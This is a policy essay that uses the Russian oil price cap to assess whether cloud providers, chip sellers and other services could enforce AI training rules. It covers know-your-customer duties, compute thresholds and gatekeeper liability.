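# Enforcing AI training rules through cloud providers and other services: lessons from the oil price cap

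## How the oil price cap works and how AI computing is sold

The oil price cap is a sanctions rule that the G7, the EU and several partner countries have applied to Russian oil since December 2022. Under it, companies in those countries may ship, insure or finance a cargo of Russian oil for a buyer elsewhere only if the oil sold at or below a set price. The governments that adopted the cap, known as the price cap coalition, have no power over the seller in Russia and little over the buyer, usually in India or China, so the rule applies to the companies that provide these services.

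Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would work like the oil price cap. To train an advanced AI model, a developer needs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and many developers rent them from cloud providers, which sell access to computers in their data centres. A government with no power over a foreign developer may still have power over the cloud provider, and could forbid it to serve anyone who breaks the rules on training. The price cap has operated under considerable strain for four years, and its record gives some idea of how well a similar arrangement for AI would work.

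### A cargo from the Baltic to India

In a hypothetical but typical sale, a tanker loads about 700,000 barrels of Urals, Russia's main grade of crude, at the Baltic port of Primorsk. The seller is probably Rosneft or Lukoil. Together they produce around 55% of Russia's oil, according to US Treasury figures in *Crude Awakening* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Willkie. The US sanctioned both companies in October 2025, so Americans are barred from dealing with them at any price. A trading company, perhaps in Dubai, often buys the oil at the port and resells it to the refinery.

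The trader charters a tanker, whose owner may well be Greek. *Sanction in limbo* (Liboreiro, 2026) cites a Financial Times estimate that Greek shipping companies earned at least 3.8 billion dollars from carrying Russian oil over three years. The tanker is also registered in a country, called its flag state, whose law governs it. Owners can choose a flag state with which they have no other connection, and many choose Liberia or the Marshall Islands.

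No careful port or charterer will accept a loaded tanker without protection and indemnity insurance, which covers damage the ship causes to others, especially from oil spills. Mutual clubs owned by shipowners sell most of this insurance, and Britain leads the market. A bank lends the trader the purchase price or guarantees payment to the seller until the refinery pays. About a month after loading, the tanker unloads in Gujarat, on India's west coast.

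The oil went from Russia to India, and neither country belongs to the coalition. The cap applies because the voyage relied on a Greek shipowner, a British insurer and possibly a European bank, each of which answers to a coalition government. Without such firms, the cap does not apply. *Strengthening Enforcement of the Russian Oil Price Cap* (Johnson and Wolfram, 2024) gives the example of a Chinese trader who ships oil on a Chinese vessel to a Chinese refinery, pays in rubles through a Chinese bank and insures with a Russian company.

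Russian oil cargoes commonly used Western services when the cap began, but only a minority do now. The Maritime Executive's *Hungary Scuppers EU Maritime Services Ban for Russian Oil Cargoes* put the share of Russian oil exports on "compliant" tankers, including Greek-controlled ones, at about a fifth in February 2026. Most of the rest travels on the shadow fleet, tankers that carry sanctioned oil without coalition services.

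### A ban with an exception

The oil price cap began as a harsher plan, announced by the EU in May 2022, to stop importing Russian oil by sea and to forbid EU firms to provide services for Russian seaborne oil going anywhere else. An import ban alone would mostly have sent the tankers to other ports. The services ban could have left much of the oil stranded, because Western firms played a major part in moving and insuring it.

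Johnson and Wolfram recount that many analysts expected the two measures together to keep 1 to 2 million barrels a day off the market. Russia was exporting about 7.5 million barrels a day and the world was consuming a little over 100 million, so the expected loss was 1 to 2% of world consumption. Even a loss that small would require a large price increase to bring demand down to match supply, because people and firms cut their oil use very little in the short run when the price rises.

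Made-up but reasonable numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a 10% rise in price reduces consumption by 1%. Losing 2 million barrels a day of Russian oil would then raise the world price by about 20%. Russia would sell 27% less oil, but if it still received the world price, its revenue would fall by only 12%. Every importing country would pay about a fifth more per barrel.

With inflation already high, the Biden administration persuaded the Europeans to let the services continue for oil sold at or below a set price. The cap therefore has two conflicting aims: to cut what Russia earns from its oil and to keep that oil on the market. It relied on a guess that a government in need of cash would rather sell at 60 dollars a barrel than leave the oil in the ground. The guess was right about volume, as Russian exports were still near 7.5 million barrels a day in early 2024. It is harder to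 tell how much revenue the cap has cost Russia.

In law the oil price cap is still a ban, which is easiest to see in Britain. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFSI, describes the cap as an exception to a ban on maritime services in its *UK Maritime Services Ban and Oil Price Cap Industry Guidance* (2025). According to Mayer Brown's *UK Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026), a general licence permits firms to carry Russian oil by sea and provide associated services if the price paid is no higher than the cap. Otherwise, a British insurer may not cover the cargo. The Baltic Exchange's *UK and EU announce further reduction in price cap on Russian crude* lists transport, insurance, reinsurance and financing among the services the measure covers.

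The insurer usually does not see the price directly. It breaks the law if it knew, or would have known after proper checks, that the oil sold above the cap. It therefore collects an attestation, a signed statement that the price was within the cap. If the statement later proves false, an insurer that relied on it in good faith has a safe harbour, meaning it is protected from penalties.

The cap doesn't cover Russian crude that leaves by pipeline, or fuel that a refinery in another country makes from Russian crude. It applies to every resale while the oil is at sea and ends with the first sale on land. Once the oil has been landed and the Indian refiner has bought it, later sales can be at any price.

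Russia responded with a presidential decree that, since February 2023, has barred its companies from supplying oil under any contract that refers, directly or indirectly, to the price cap. In June 2026 Vladimir Putin extended the decree to the end of 2027, as S&P Global's *Putin extends Russian oil ban tied to G7, EU price cap* (2026) reports. Russian companies may still sell oil for less than the cap, but they may not commit to doing so in the contract.

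### The cap since 2022

| Date | Change to the rule |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | The coalition caps crude at 60 dollars a barrel |
| 5 February 2023 | Caps on refined products take effect: 100 dollars for high-value products such as diesel, 45 dollars for low-value ones such as fuel oil |
| 3 September 2025 | The EU and the UK lower the crude cap to 47.60 dollars |
| 1 February 2026 | The EU and the UK lower it again, to 44.10 dollars |
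| 23 April 2026 | The EU adopts the legal basis for a full ban on maritime services, without a start date |
| 23 July 2026 | The EU suspends further adjustment until July 2027, leaving the cap at 44.10 dollars |

The coalition could have changed the original 60-dollar cap at any time but left it in place for nearly three years. In July 2025 the EU switched to a formula. Every six months the European Commission takes the average market price of Russian crude over 22 weeks and subtracts 15%. If the result differs from the current cap by more than 5%, it becomes the new cap. The European Commission's *Commission notice related to the Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/124* (2026) gives the first calculation under the formula. Urals had averaged 51.9 dollars, so the new cap was 44.1, about 7% below the previous cap. Coalition firms may therefore serve the cargo from Primorsk only if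 the oil cost no more than about 31 million dollars.

The United States stayed out of the moving cap, as Insurance Journal's *EU May Keep Russian Oil Price Cap Unchanged at $44 Per Barrel* (2026) notes, so the coalition has had more than one price since September 2025. At the end of February 2026, the US and Israel attacked Iran, the Strait of Hormuz closed and oil prices rose sharply. In March, Washington issued a temporary licence for Russian oil already at sea. Reed Smith's *Temporary US sanctions relief for Russian seaborne oil products* explains that the licence also paused the US price cap, while the European and British caps stayed in force. The relief expired in mid-May, according to Euromaidan Press' *Washington lets the Russian oil loophole expire*.

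Under the EU's formula, the same price spike would have raised the cap to about 58 dollars at the July review, just when Russia was profiting from the war in the Gulf, according to *EU waters down 21st Russia sanctions as member states push back* (Aris, 2026). The EU instead suspended the formula until July 2027, with an earlier review allowed in exceptional market conditions (European Commission, *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia*, 2026). The cap remains at 44.10 dollars (White & Case, *EU adopts 21st sanctions package against Russia*, 2026).

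The freeze may change how the cap works more than its designers intended. A formula result of 58 dollars implies an average Urals price of about 68 dollars, and the frozen cap of 44.10 dollars is about 35% below that. Russia might accept a 15% discount to get good ships and sound insurance, but it has much less reason to accept 35%. If no seller accepts the capped price, the cap has the same effect as the ban it replaced.

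The EU came close to reinstating that ban outright in 2026. In February the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed ending the cap and forbidding all maritime services for Russian crude. Hungary blocked the sanctions package containing the proposal that month. Greece and Malta, which have large shipping industries, argued that foreign competitors would take over the business, and after the oil shock they threatened a veto unless the whole G7 joined in. In April the EU adopted the ban in principle. According to the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026), the start date depends on a later decision by the member states, in coordination with the G7. They have not made that decision. The Commission did not propose activating the ban in June, and a 23 November article on its latest proposals, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Brussels unveils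 22nd Russia sanctions package draft* (2026), does not mention it.

The dispute was partly about enforcement. Sweden's foreign minister, Maria Malmer Stenergard, told Liboreiro that a full ban would be easier to enforce than the cap, and on that point she is surely right. An insurer obeying a ban has to know only whether the oil is Russian, which the loading port will usually show, but an insurer obeying the cap also has to know the price, which is set in a private contract between two other companies. Isaac Levi, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, preferred rigorous enforcement of the cap, because an abrupt ban could raise world prices and so return to Russia some of the revenue it had lost. Allowing the trade on a condition avoids disrupting the market, but somebody has to check that the condition is met.

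### A training run, from chip to model

AI developers measure a training run by the amount of arithmetic in it. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind that computers use for fractions and very large quantities. For the most common designs there is a handy approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (parameters in the model) × (tokens of training data)

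Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that developers split text into. Meta trained the largest version of its 2024 model Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published.

Suppose that a developer without its own chips plans a training run of 10^25 FLOP. It might use Nvidia's H100, which was introduced in 2022 and has since been followed by faster chips. Nvidia designs its chips in California, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and other companies build them into servers, often eight to a machine. An H100 can perform nearly 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, but a large run gets perhaps 40% of that because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would complete the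 run in about 29 days.

The chips go into a data centre, which supplies power, cooling and fast connections between machines. Running 10,000 H100s takes about 14 megawatts. The company that owns the building may only rent it to a tenant that owns the servers. That tenant is often the cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle are among the largest providers, and newer firms such as CoreWeave specialise in AI chips. The provider sells computing time by the chip-hour, or reserves a whole cluster for one customer for months or years. This run takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed 2 dollars per chip-hour, it costs 14 million dollars, less than half the value of the oil in the tanker.

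A developer may buy computing time through a reseller, a company that buys it in bulk from the provider and sells it under its own contracts. The provider's customer is then the reseller, and the developer's name need not appear in the provider's accounts. Resellers can also sell to other resellers. The developer, which may be on another continent, sends its code and data over a network, monitors the run remotely and downloads the finished parameters at the end. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the download is about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

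A developer that owns its chips doesn't need a cloud provider. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 on its own machines, so a rule enforced through cloud providers would not have applied to that training run.

US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), because they apply to chips rather than training runs. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is working on. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The rules multiply by length so that a maker cannot change the score just by quoting the speed at another precision. The version that the US Commerce Department issued in October 2023 set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. A cluster's aggregate TPP is the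 sum of its chips' TPPs, about 158 million for the 10,000 H100s.

TPP measures how fast a chip can work, and an official can check it in the chip's specification before the chip leaves the factory. FLOP measures the total computation done, so a rule written in FLOP requires someone to track use over time. A small cluster running for a year can reach the same total as a large one running for a month. It is a separate legal question whether export rules also cover a foreign customer who only rents a chip over the internet.

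### What a rule on training might require

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal threshold in FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore carries systemic risk, once the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is less capable than the amount of computation suggests. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The Act does not require a cloud provider to withhold its chips from a developer that ignores these duties.

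Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined stricter rules for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block a training run it considered too dangerous. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his rules a developer with a much stronger new model would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

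If a government made cloud access depend on rules like these, the provider's checks would vary widely by rule. The lightest rule is a duty to report a run, under which the developer files a notice with a regulator and the provider asks for the receipt. For a required safety test, the provider could ask for a certificate, although a test of the finished model comes too late to stop the training that produced it. Under a licence, the developer may not begin until the regulator has approved the run, and the provider needs only to confirm that the licence is genuine and covers that run. Amodei's power to block is less strict than a licence, since training may go ahead unless the government intervenes.

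A waiting period is harder for a provider to enforce. Amodei's version restricts what a developer does with an existing model, so the provider would have to know which model was running on its machines and whether it was being used for AI research. A ceiling on compute, which would forbid any training run above a given number of FLOP, would be fairly simple to enforce for a run on one cluster. But a developer can split the training between two providers, and then neither sees the total.

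### Know your customer

A cloud provider cannot apply any of these conditions without knowing who its customer is. The term for the duty to identify customers, know-your-customer (KYC), comes from banking. In the United States, the duty grew out of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records and report large cash transactions so that investigators could trace criminal money. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force, whose standards against money laundering led most of the world's banks to identify their customers. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required American banks to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account.

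A 2016 US Treasury rule sets out what the duty had come to include. The bank must verify the customer's identity. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, including anyone with a stake of 25% or more. It must understand what the account is for so that it can tell what would be normal, keep watching for transactions that do not fit, and report the suspicious ones.

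A KYC rule applied to computing would require a cloud provider to verify who is renting its chips, look for the beneficial owner behind a shell company, ask what the computing is for, and watch for prohibited use. If the customer rents through a reseller, the rule must also specify whether the provider or the reseller does the checking.

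## The argument for enforcing AI rules through service providers

Governments often enforce a rule by penalising someone other than the person who breaks it. An employer may pay a fine for hiring people who have no right to work, and an accountant may be liable for a client's fraud. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) analyses one form of this, gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who could disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. The British insurer of a Russian oil cargo is a gatekeeper, and a cloud provider with a KYC duty would be another.

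### When gatekeepers work

*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for using gatekeepers and applies them to the internet. First, the misconduct must be serious, and feasible penalties on the wrongdoer must fail to deter it. Second, gatekeepers must not already have enough reason to step in on their own. Third, they must be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce them to detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent customers, who face the same checks as guilty ones.

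Russian oil easily meets the condition about penalties, because no coalition court can make a Russian company sell for less. Only some AI developers meet it. A developer in a country that ignores the rule is as far out of reach as Rosneft, but the US government can fine a developer in California without going through its cloud provider. For domestic developers, a gatekeeper is useful mainly as a second source of information, which is a weaker reason for having one than the coalition had with oil.

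Enforcement through gatekeepers has failed before because people could switch to alternatives. Zittrain describes how copyright owners could act against online file sharing while it depended on central websites or services. Newer peer-to-peer software connected users directly, often with no company to shut down. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed such software, but people kept distributing and using it.

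Kraakman also named three gatekeeper roles, which differ in how much the gatekeeper does. A bouncer turns away customers who fail a simple test, a whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities, and a chaperone knows a customer well enough to monitor and influence what it does. An insurer collecting attestations is close to a bouncer. A cloud provider that hosts a developer for months seems better placed to be a chaperone, but its contracts usually forbid it to look at the developer's work.

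A badly designed duty can discourage gatekeepers from looking for violations. Zittrain describes two American court cases about defamatory material posted online by subscribers. CompuServe escaped liability in 1991 because the court wrongly believed that the company could not screen what people uploaded. Prodigy did screen its bulletin boards, and for that reason another court held it to the stricter standard of a publisher in 1995. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision by statute. If the law penalised cloud providers only for violations they knew about, they would have a similar reason not to look for them. The price cap avoids this by also holding insurers responsible for what proper checks would have revealed.

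### The case for cloud providers

Egan and Heim (2023) made the most developed proposal for AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to extend banks' know-your-customer duty to companies that supply very large amounts of computing power. They began by arguing that under export controls, a country cannot take back a chip or control its use once the chip has gone abroad. A provider that rents out the chip instead knows how many hours each customer uses it and can cut the customer off at any time.

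They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, for reasons much like those the Biden administration had for preferring the price cap to a full ban on services. A ban would push those customers towards other suppliers or Chinese chips. American companies would lose the business, and the US government would no longer be able to see what the customers were doing.

The duty would begin at a threshold measured in total FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models would have qualified. The government would review the threshold regularly, since better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less computing. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could estimate a customer's FLOP without seeing any code. They would set warnings at, say, 50% and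 80% of the threshold and cut off any customer who reached it without passing the checks. The estimate would be rough because developers also rent chips for trial runs, which may bring their total computing to two to four times what the final training takes.

Providers would carry out the usual KYC checks on customers above the threshold and their senior managers, keep records, and report anyone who fitted a high-risk profile defined by the government. Warning signs might include unclear funding or a request for far more computing than the leading models need. The Commerce Department would run the scheme. It could order a provider to stop serving a customer, and it could penalise providers that neglected their duties. Egan and Heim wanted substantial penalties because few American banks had reported large cash transactions as required until 1985, when a 500,000-dollar penalty against the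 Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

A year later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) described four roles for providers. As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it records how much computing each customer uses. As a verifier, it checks who the customer is and whether the computing matches what the customer has told the provider. As an enforcer, it limits or refuses access.

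Suppose developers must notify the government before any training run above a certain size, and a customer says it is training several small models, each below the limit. As record keeper, the provider has the usage data, and as verifier, it compares them with the customer's account. If the pattern looks like one large run, the provider can act as enforcer by reporting the customer or suspending the work until it has an explanation. The provider is a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense only as enforcer, because it withholds nothing in its other roles. It uses records and verification to decide when to withhold service. Security protects the customer and does little to expose violations, although a regulator worried about stolen models would still want it.

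### Five premises

The price cap and the proposals for cloud providers depend on the same argument. A government can control an activity beyond its direct reach by setting conditions on a service if:

1. the activity needs the service;
2. most of the companies that provide the service are in countries willing to enforce the rule;
3. a provider can tell permitted use from forbidden use;
4. a customer who loses the service can replace it only slowly and at high cost;
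5. providers and their governments gain more by enforcing the rule than by looking away.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 spell out Kraakman's condition that wrongdoers have no good alternative, and premise 3 corresponds to the condition on detection. Premise 5 matters more across borders than within one country, because each government in a coalition decides for itself how strictly to enforce the rules. Later sections test premises 3 to 5. Market figures are enough for a first test of premises 1 and 2.

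### Tankers and their insurers

Oil that leaves Russia by sea needs a tanker, and the tanker needs insurance because ports, charterers and an international convention on oil pollution require it.

When the cap began, insurance was much more concentrated than shipping. The International Group of P&I Clubs, an association of about a dozen mutual insurers, covered roughly 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage and, by the usual estimate, about 95% of its tankers. The clubs operated mainly from Britain, Norway, Sweden, Japan and the United States. Greek owners, the largest national group, controlled roughly 30% of tanker capacity, and all owners in the coalition, including the Greeks, controlled perhaps half.

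Insurance was easier to replace than tankers, although it had seemed to give the coalition the most control over the trade. A new tanker takes years to order and build, but another insurer can issue a policy in a day, and that policy is good enough if the port accepts it.

Russia also needed many tankers. Exporting 7.5 million barrels a day in cargoes the size of the one from Primorsk would require about 11 departures a day. If each round trip took two months, more than 600 tankers would be in use at once. Some of the oil leaves by pipeline or goes to nearer ports, but Russia would still have needed several hundred tankers, and it could not quickly find that many outside the coalition. Premises 1 and 2 were both true for oil in December 2022.

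### Who owns the AI chips

A large training run need not use rented chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The amounts are in H100-equivalents, which convert other chips into H100s according to their top speed. The suppliers in the right-hand column come mainly from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

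| Developer | Computing in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Mostly its own chips |

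These central estimates have wide margins, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The estimates also include computing that developers use for research and for serving customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly everything, account for 48% of the total, so a rule on rented chips alone would have missed about half of the computing at these five developers. Premise 1 holds for chips but only partly for cloud rental.

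Premise 2 looks stronger for AI than it did for oil. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All five are American, so the US government alone has authority over a larger share of AI computing power than the whole coalition had of tankers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25% of the world total. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or those they rent abroad. In the cloud market as a whole, Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026).

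Market share can be a poor guide to leverage, however, because one training run needs only a small fraction of the world's chips. If 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's supply, the total is about 20 million. The run of 10^25 FLOP described earlier used 10,000 H100s for a month, or 0.05% of that total. Chinese companies have about a million H100-equivalents, enough for a hundred such runs at once, though their chips are spread over many sites and mostly used for other work. A run ten times larger would take a tenth of their chips for a month, and one a hundred times larger would take all of them.

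A developer needs only one suitable cluster to escape a rule on training, whereas Russia needed more than a few dozen tankers to escape the cap. Concentrated ownership therefore gives a government real power over the largest runs but much less over a run near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that the five leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's computing supply, which leaves plenty outside them.

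### Other services a developer needs

A government could attach the same condition to other services, as the coalition did with shipping, insurance and finance.

| Service | Who supplies it | Effect of withdrawal on a working cluster | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental | Mostly the large American cloud companies, plus smaller specialists | Training stops at once | Moderate for a small run, hard for a very large one |
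| Chip sales | Nvidia, Google and a few other designers, with most manufacturing at TSMC | None on chips already delivered | Hard for the best chips |
| Vendor software and support | Usually the company that designed the chip | Updates and repairs stop, but installed software still works | Moderate, with skilled engineers |
| Data-centre leasing | Many landlords in many countries | The tenant must move its servers | Fairly easy, but moving takes months |
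| Lending | Banks and investment funds worldwide | The lender may demand its money back | Easy for a rich developer |
| Insurance | Many competing insurers | None on the computing itself | Easy, and an owner without debts can do without |
| Power | Usually one local grid | Training stops at once | Hard in the short run |

Chip sales are the main alternative to cloud rental as a point of control. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that four or five customers bring in about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so Nvidia would have few large buyers to check. But Nvidia does not control the whole supply. Google's own chips provide almost 4 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the world's AI computing. In China, Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source, at least by rated speed. A seller also loses its power over the buyer once the chips are delivered, while a cloud provider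 keeps it throughout the training run.

Insurance is very important for enforcing the oil price cap, but it gives almost no leverage over AI. Tankers have to enter other people's ports, where port authorities can demand proof of insurance. A data centre doesn't move, and usually only a lender or landlord would object if it were uninsured.

Data centre landlords and lenders can give limited help with enforcement. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, about what a large training run needed at the time. American technology companies owned most of them, but that still leaves many possible landlords. Some data centres serve as security for loans, and a lender could make compliance with AI rules a term of the contract. The lender would have that power only until the borrower repaid the loan, and would be reluctant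 to bankrupt a borrower that was paying on time.

A data centre cannot run without electricity, and large generators take time to obtain. But the electricity company is almost always in the same country as the data centre, and a government that could order the company to disconnect a developer could instead order the developer to follow the rules.

A rule on several services may be stronger than a rule on one, or it may let each company leave the checking to the others. The legal article *Multiple Gatekeepers* argues that when a business transaction has several gatekeepers, how well each deters fraud can depend on the others. The same is true of cloud rental and chip sales, because a developer that cannot rent chips will try to buy them. A condition on rental therefore does little unless chip sellers apply it too.

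### A developer that rents from nobody

The argument is hardest to apply to a developer with 10,000 H100s in its own data centre. If the developer is in a country willing to enforce the rule, the government can regulate it directly, as it would a chemical plant. Heim and colleagues would also treat the developer as its own compute provider, so that it could not avoid a reporting duty by describing its use as internal.

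That closes a gap in the law, but it makes the same company both the gatekeeper and the possible wrongdoer. An insurer that refuses a tanker's cargo loses one premium, while a developer that stops its own training run may lose a model worth far more. Heim and colleagues worry about collusion even between separate companies with close financial ties, such as Microsoft and OpenAI. They suggest outside scrutiny, a scheme for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for compute providers. These ideas are sensible, but they are ordinary domestic regulation, and the oil price cap offers few lessons about them.

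If the developer is in a country that will not enforce the rule, it is like the Chinese trader with a Chinese ship and a Russian insurer, because it can start a training run without any foreign company's permission. Its 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP every 29 days, or about 60 in five years. The chip seller could have demanded a promise about training before the sale, but if the developer breaks that promise, the seller can only refuse to sell it more chips.

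Refusing to sell more chips to a developer would still hurt it if it wants to compete with the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. A rival that started with the same capacity and bought no more chips would have ended the period with about 6% of OpenAI's capacity, though it could still have trained models as large as before. Control over chip sales can therefore keep such a developer away from the frontier, which may be enough if the most dangerous models are the largest, but it cannot make the developer follow rules on how it trains them.

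Heim and colleagues instead propose that the United States and its partners export advanced chips only to countries that supervise their own compute providers, much as access to American banks depends on a country's compliance with Financial Action Task Force standards. They acknowledge that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the US and its partners lead in chips.

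Few large developers are simply renters or owners of computing. Meta has its own data centres but has also signed deals to rent from Google and CoreWeave. SpaceX rents out some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic, which has rented nearly all its computing, planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. A rule that covered only rented computing would encourage more developers to buy their own, so a workable rule would have to apply to anyone who operates a large cluster, whether or not they rent it out.

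### Named customers and conditions on use

Export law distinguishes end-user controls, which depend on who the customer is, from end-use controls, which depend on what the customer will do. The US Entity List, which names foreign companies and other organisations that may receive certain American goods only under a licence, is an end-user control. A rule against supplying chips for a weapons programme is an end-use control. Egan and Heim wanted both kinds for the cloud. A company on the Entity List would need a licence to rent computing above the threshold, and the government could add controls if it found that rented computing was supporting foreign military or intelligence work.

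The oil price cap is closer to an end-use control, although it depends on the price of the oil and not on what the buyer does with it. Under both, knowing who the customer is isn't enough to tell whether a service is legal. A British insurer may cover a trader's cargo at 44 dollars a barrel but must refuse the same trader, on the same ship, at 45. The American sanctions on Rosneft are an end-user control because they apply at any price. So was the US decision in February 2024 to block ships owned by Sovcomflot, Russia's largest shipping company. Johnson and Wolfram report that the decision made even flag-state registries nervous about dealing with the company.

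A rule on how developers train their models is more like the cap than a ban on named customers, because the provider has to know something about the training run that the customer's identity does not reveal. This makes the rule harder for a provider to apply. Heim and colleagues judged it highly feasible for a provider to close a customer's account, and the big providers already do this. They judged it impossible, with 2024 techniques, to refuse service to one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

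A licence would spare the provider most of that difficulty, because a regulator would already have judged the run. Johnson and Wolfram discuss a similar proposal for oil by the researcher Craig Kennedy. Under it, only traders on an approved list could sign attestations, so insurers would rely on statements from companies that the authorities had already examined.

A condition has an advantage over a ban because the customer can meet it. A company on a banned list can only try to get off the list, hide its identity or go elsewhere. A developer that has to file a notice or pass a test can keep its cloud provider by doing so, and most developers probably would if complying were less of a burden than leaving. Complying with the oil price cap becomes expensive when the market price is well above the cap. A reporting duty would cost an AI developer almost nothing by comparison, but a ceiling on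 compute could stop it from building the model it wanted.

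## The rules on rented AI computing so far

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but until November 2026 its export rules mostly let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. The gap goes back to a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded that a company selling computing capacity over a network was not exporting anything. BIS took the same view in 2014.

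The law firm Wiley (2026) describes the reasoning in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A foreign customer could use software on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as the customer could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A rented training run fits this description well, because the chips never leave the data centre and the parameters the developer downloads at the end are its own. The result was a little like banning the sale of tankers to Russia while letting Russian companies charter them.

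### A proposal to identify cloud customers

The first American plan to regulate computer rental was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers anonymously. On his last full day in office in January 2021, Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, called for rules that would also require providers to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

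The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) combined the two duties. Before opening an account, a provider would have to find out whether the customer or any beneficial owner was foreign. If so, it would have to collect and check names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses the customer logged in from, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. Egan and Heim had wanted such checks only for the very largest users. The proposal covered foreign customers of any size, even someone renting one small server, but exempted any company whose owners were all American.

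Resellers outside the United States would have had to make the same checks. If one failed to, the provider would first ask it to correct the problem and then suspend its service. At least on paper, the reseller would check the customers who rent through it, and the provider would be accountable for the reseller.

The provider would have had 15 days to report a deal that could lead to the training of a covered model. The report would include the estimated number of operations in the run, its start and end dates, the type of chip and a description of how the developer protected the finished parameters from theft. In one of Commerce's examples, an American company that invests in a foreign developer by giving it cloud credits would have to report if it had reason to believe that the developer would use them for such a model. In another, a training run that began as an ordinary one would become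 reportable if the model turned out to be more capable than expected. Commerce left the technical definition of a covered model for later. Biden's order had used 10^26 operations as a provisional figure, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

The maximum civil penalty would have been $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. But providers would only have had to report a training run, not stop it, which would have made them whistleblowers in Kraakman's terms. Commerce could separately have barred accounts from a country or person linked to cyberattacks.

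The proposal had still not become law in March 2025. By then Trump had returned to office and revoked Biden's order, which had called for the part about training runs, but Trump's own 2021 order remained in force. The rule BIS issued in November 2026 amends the separate export regulations and does not revive the proposal.

### Rules on chip sales that also covered renting

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control the rental of AI computing by regulating chip sales. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for allies. It would also have controlled the parameters of some of the most advanced models.

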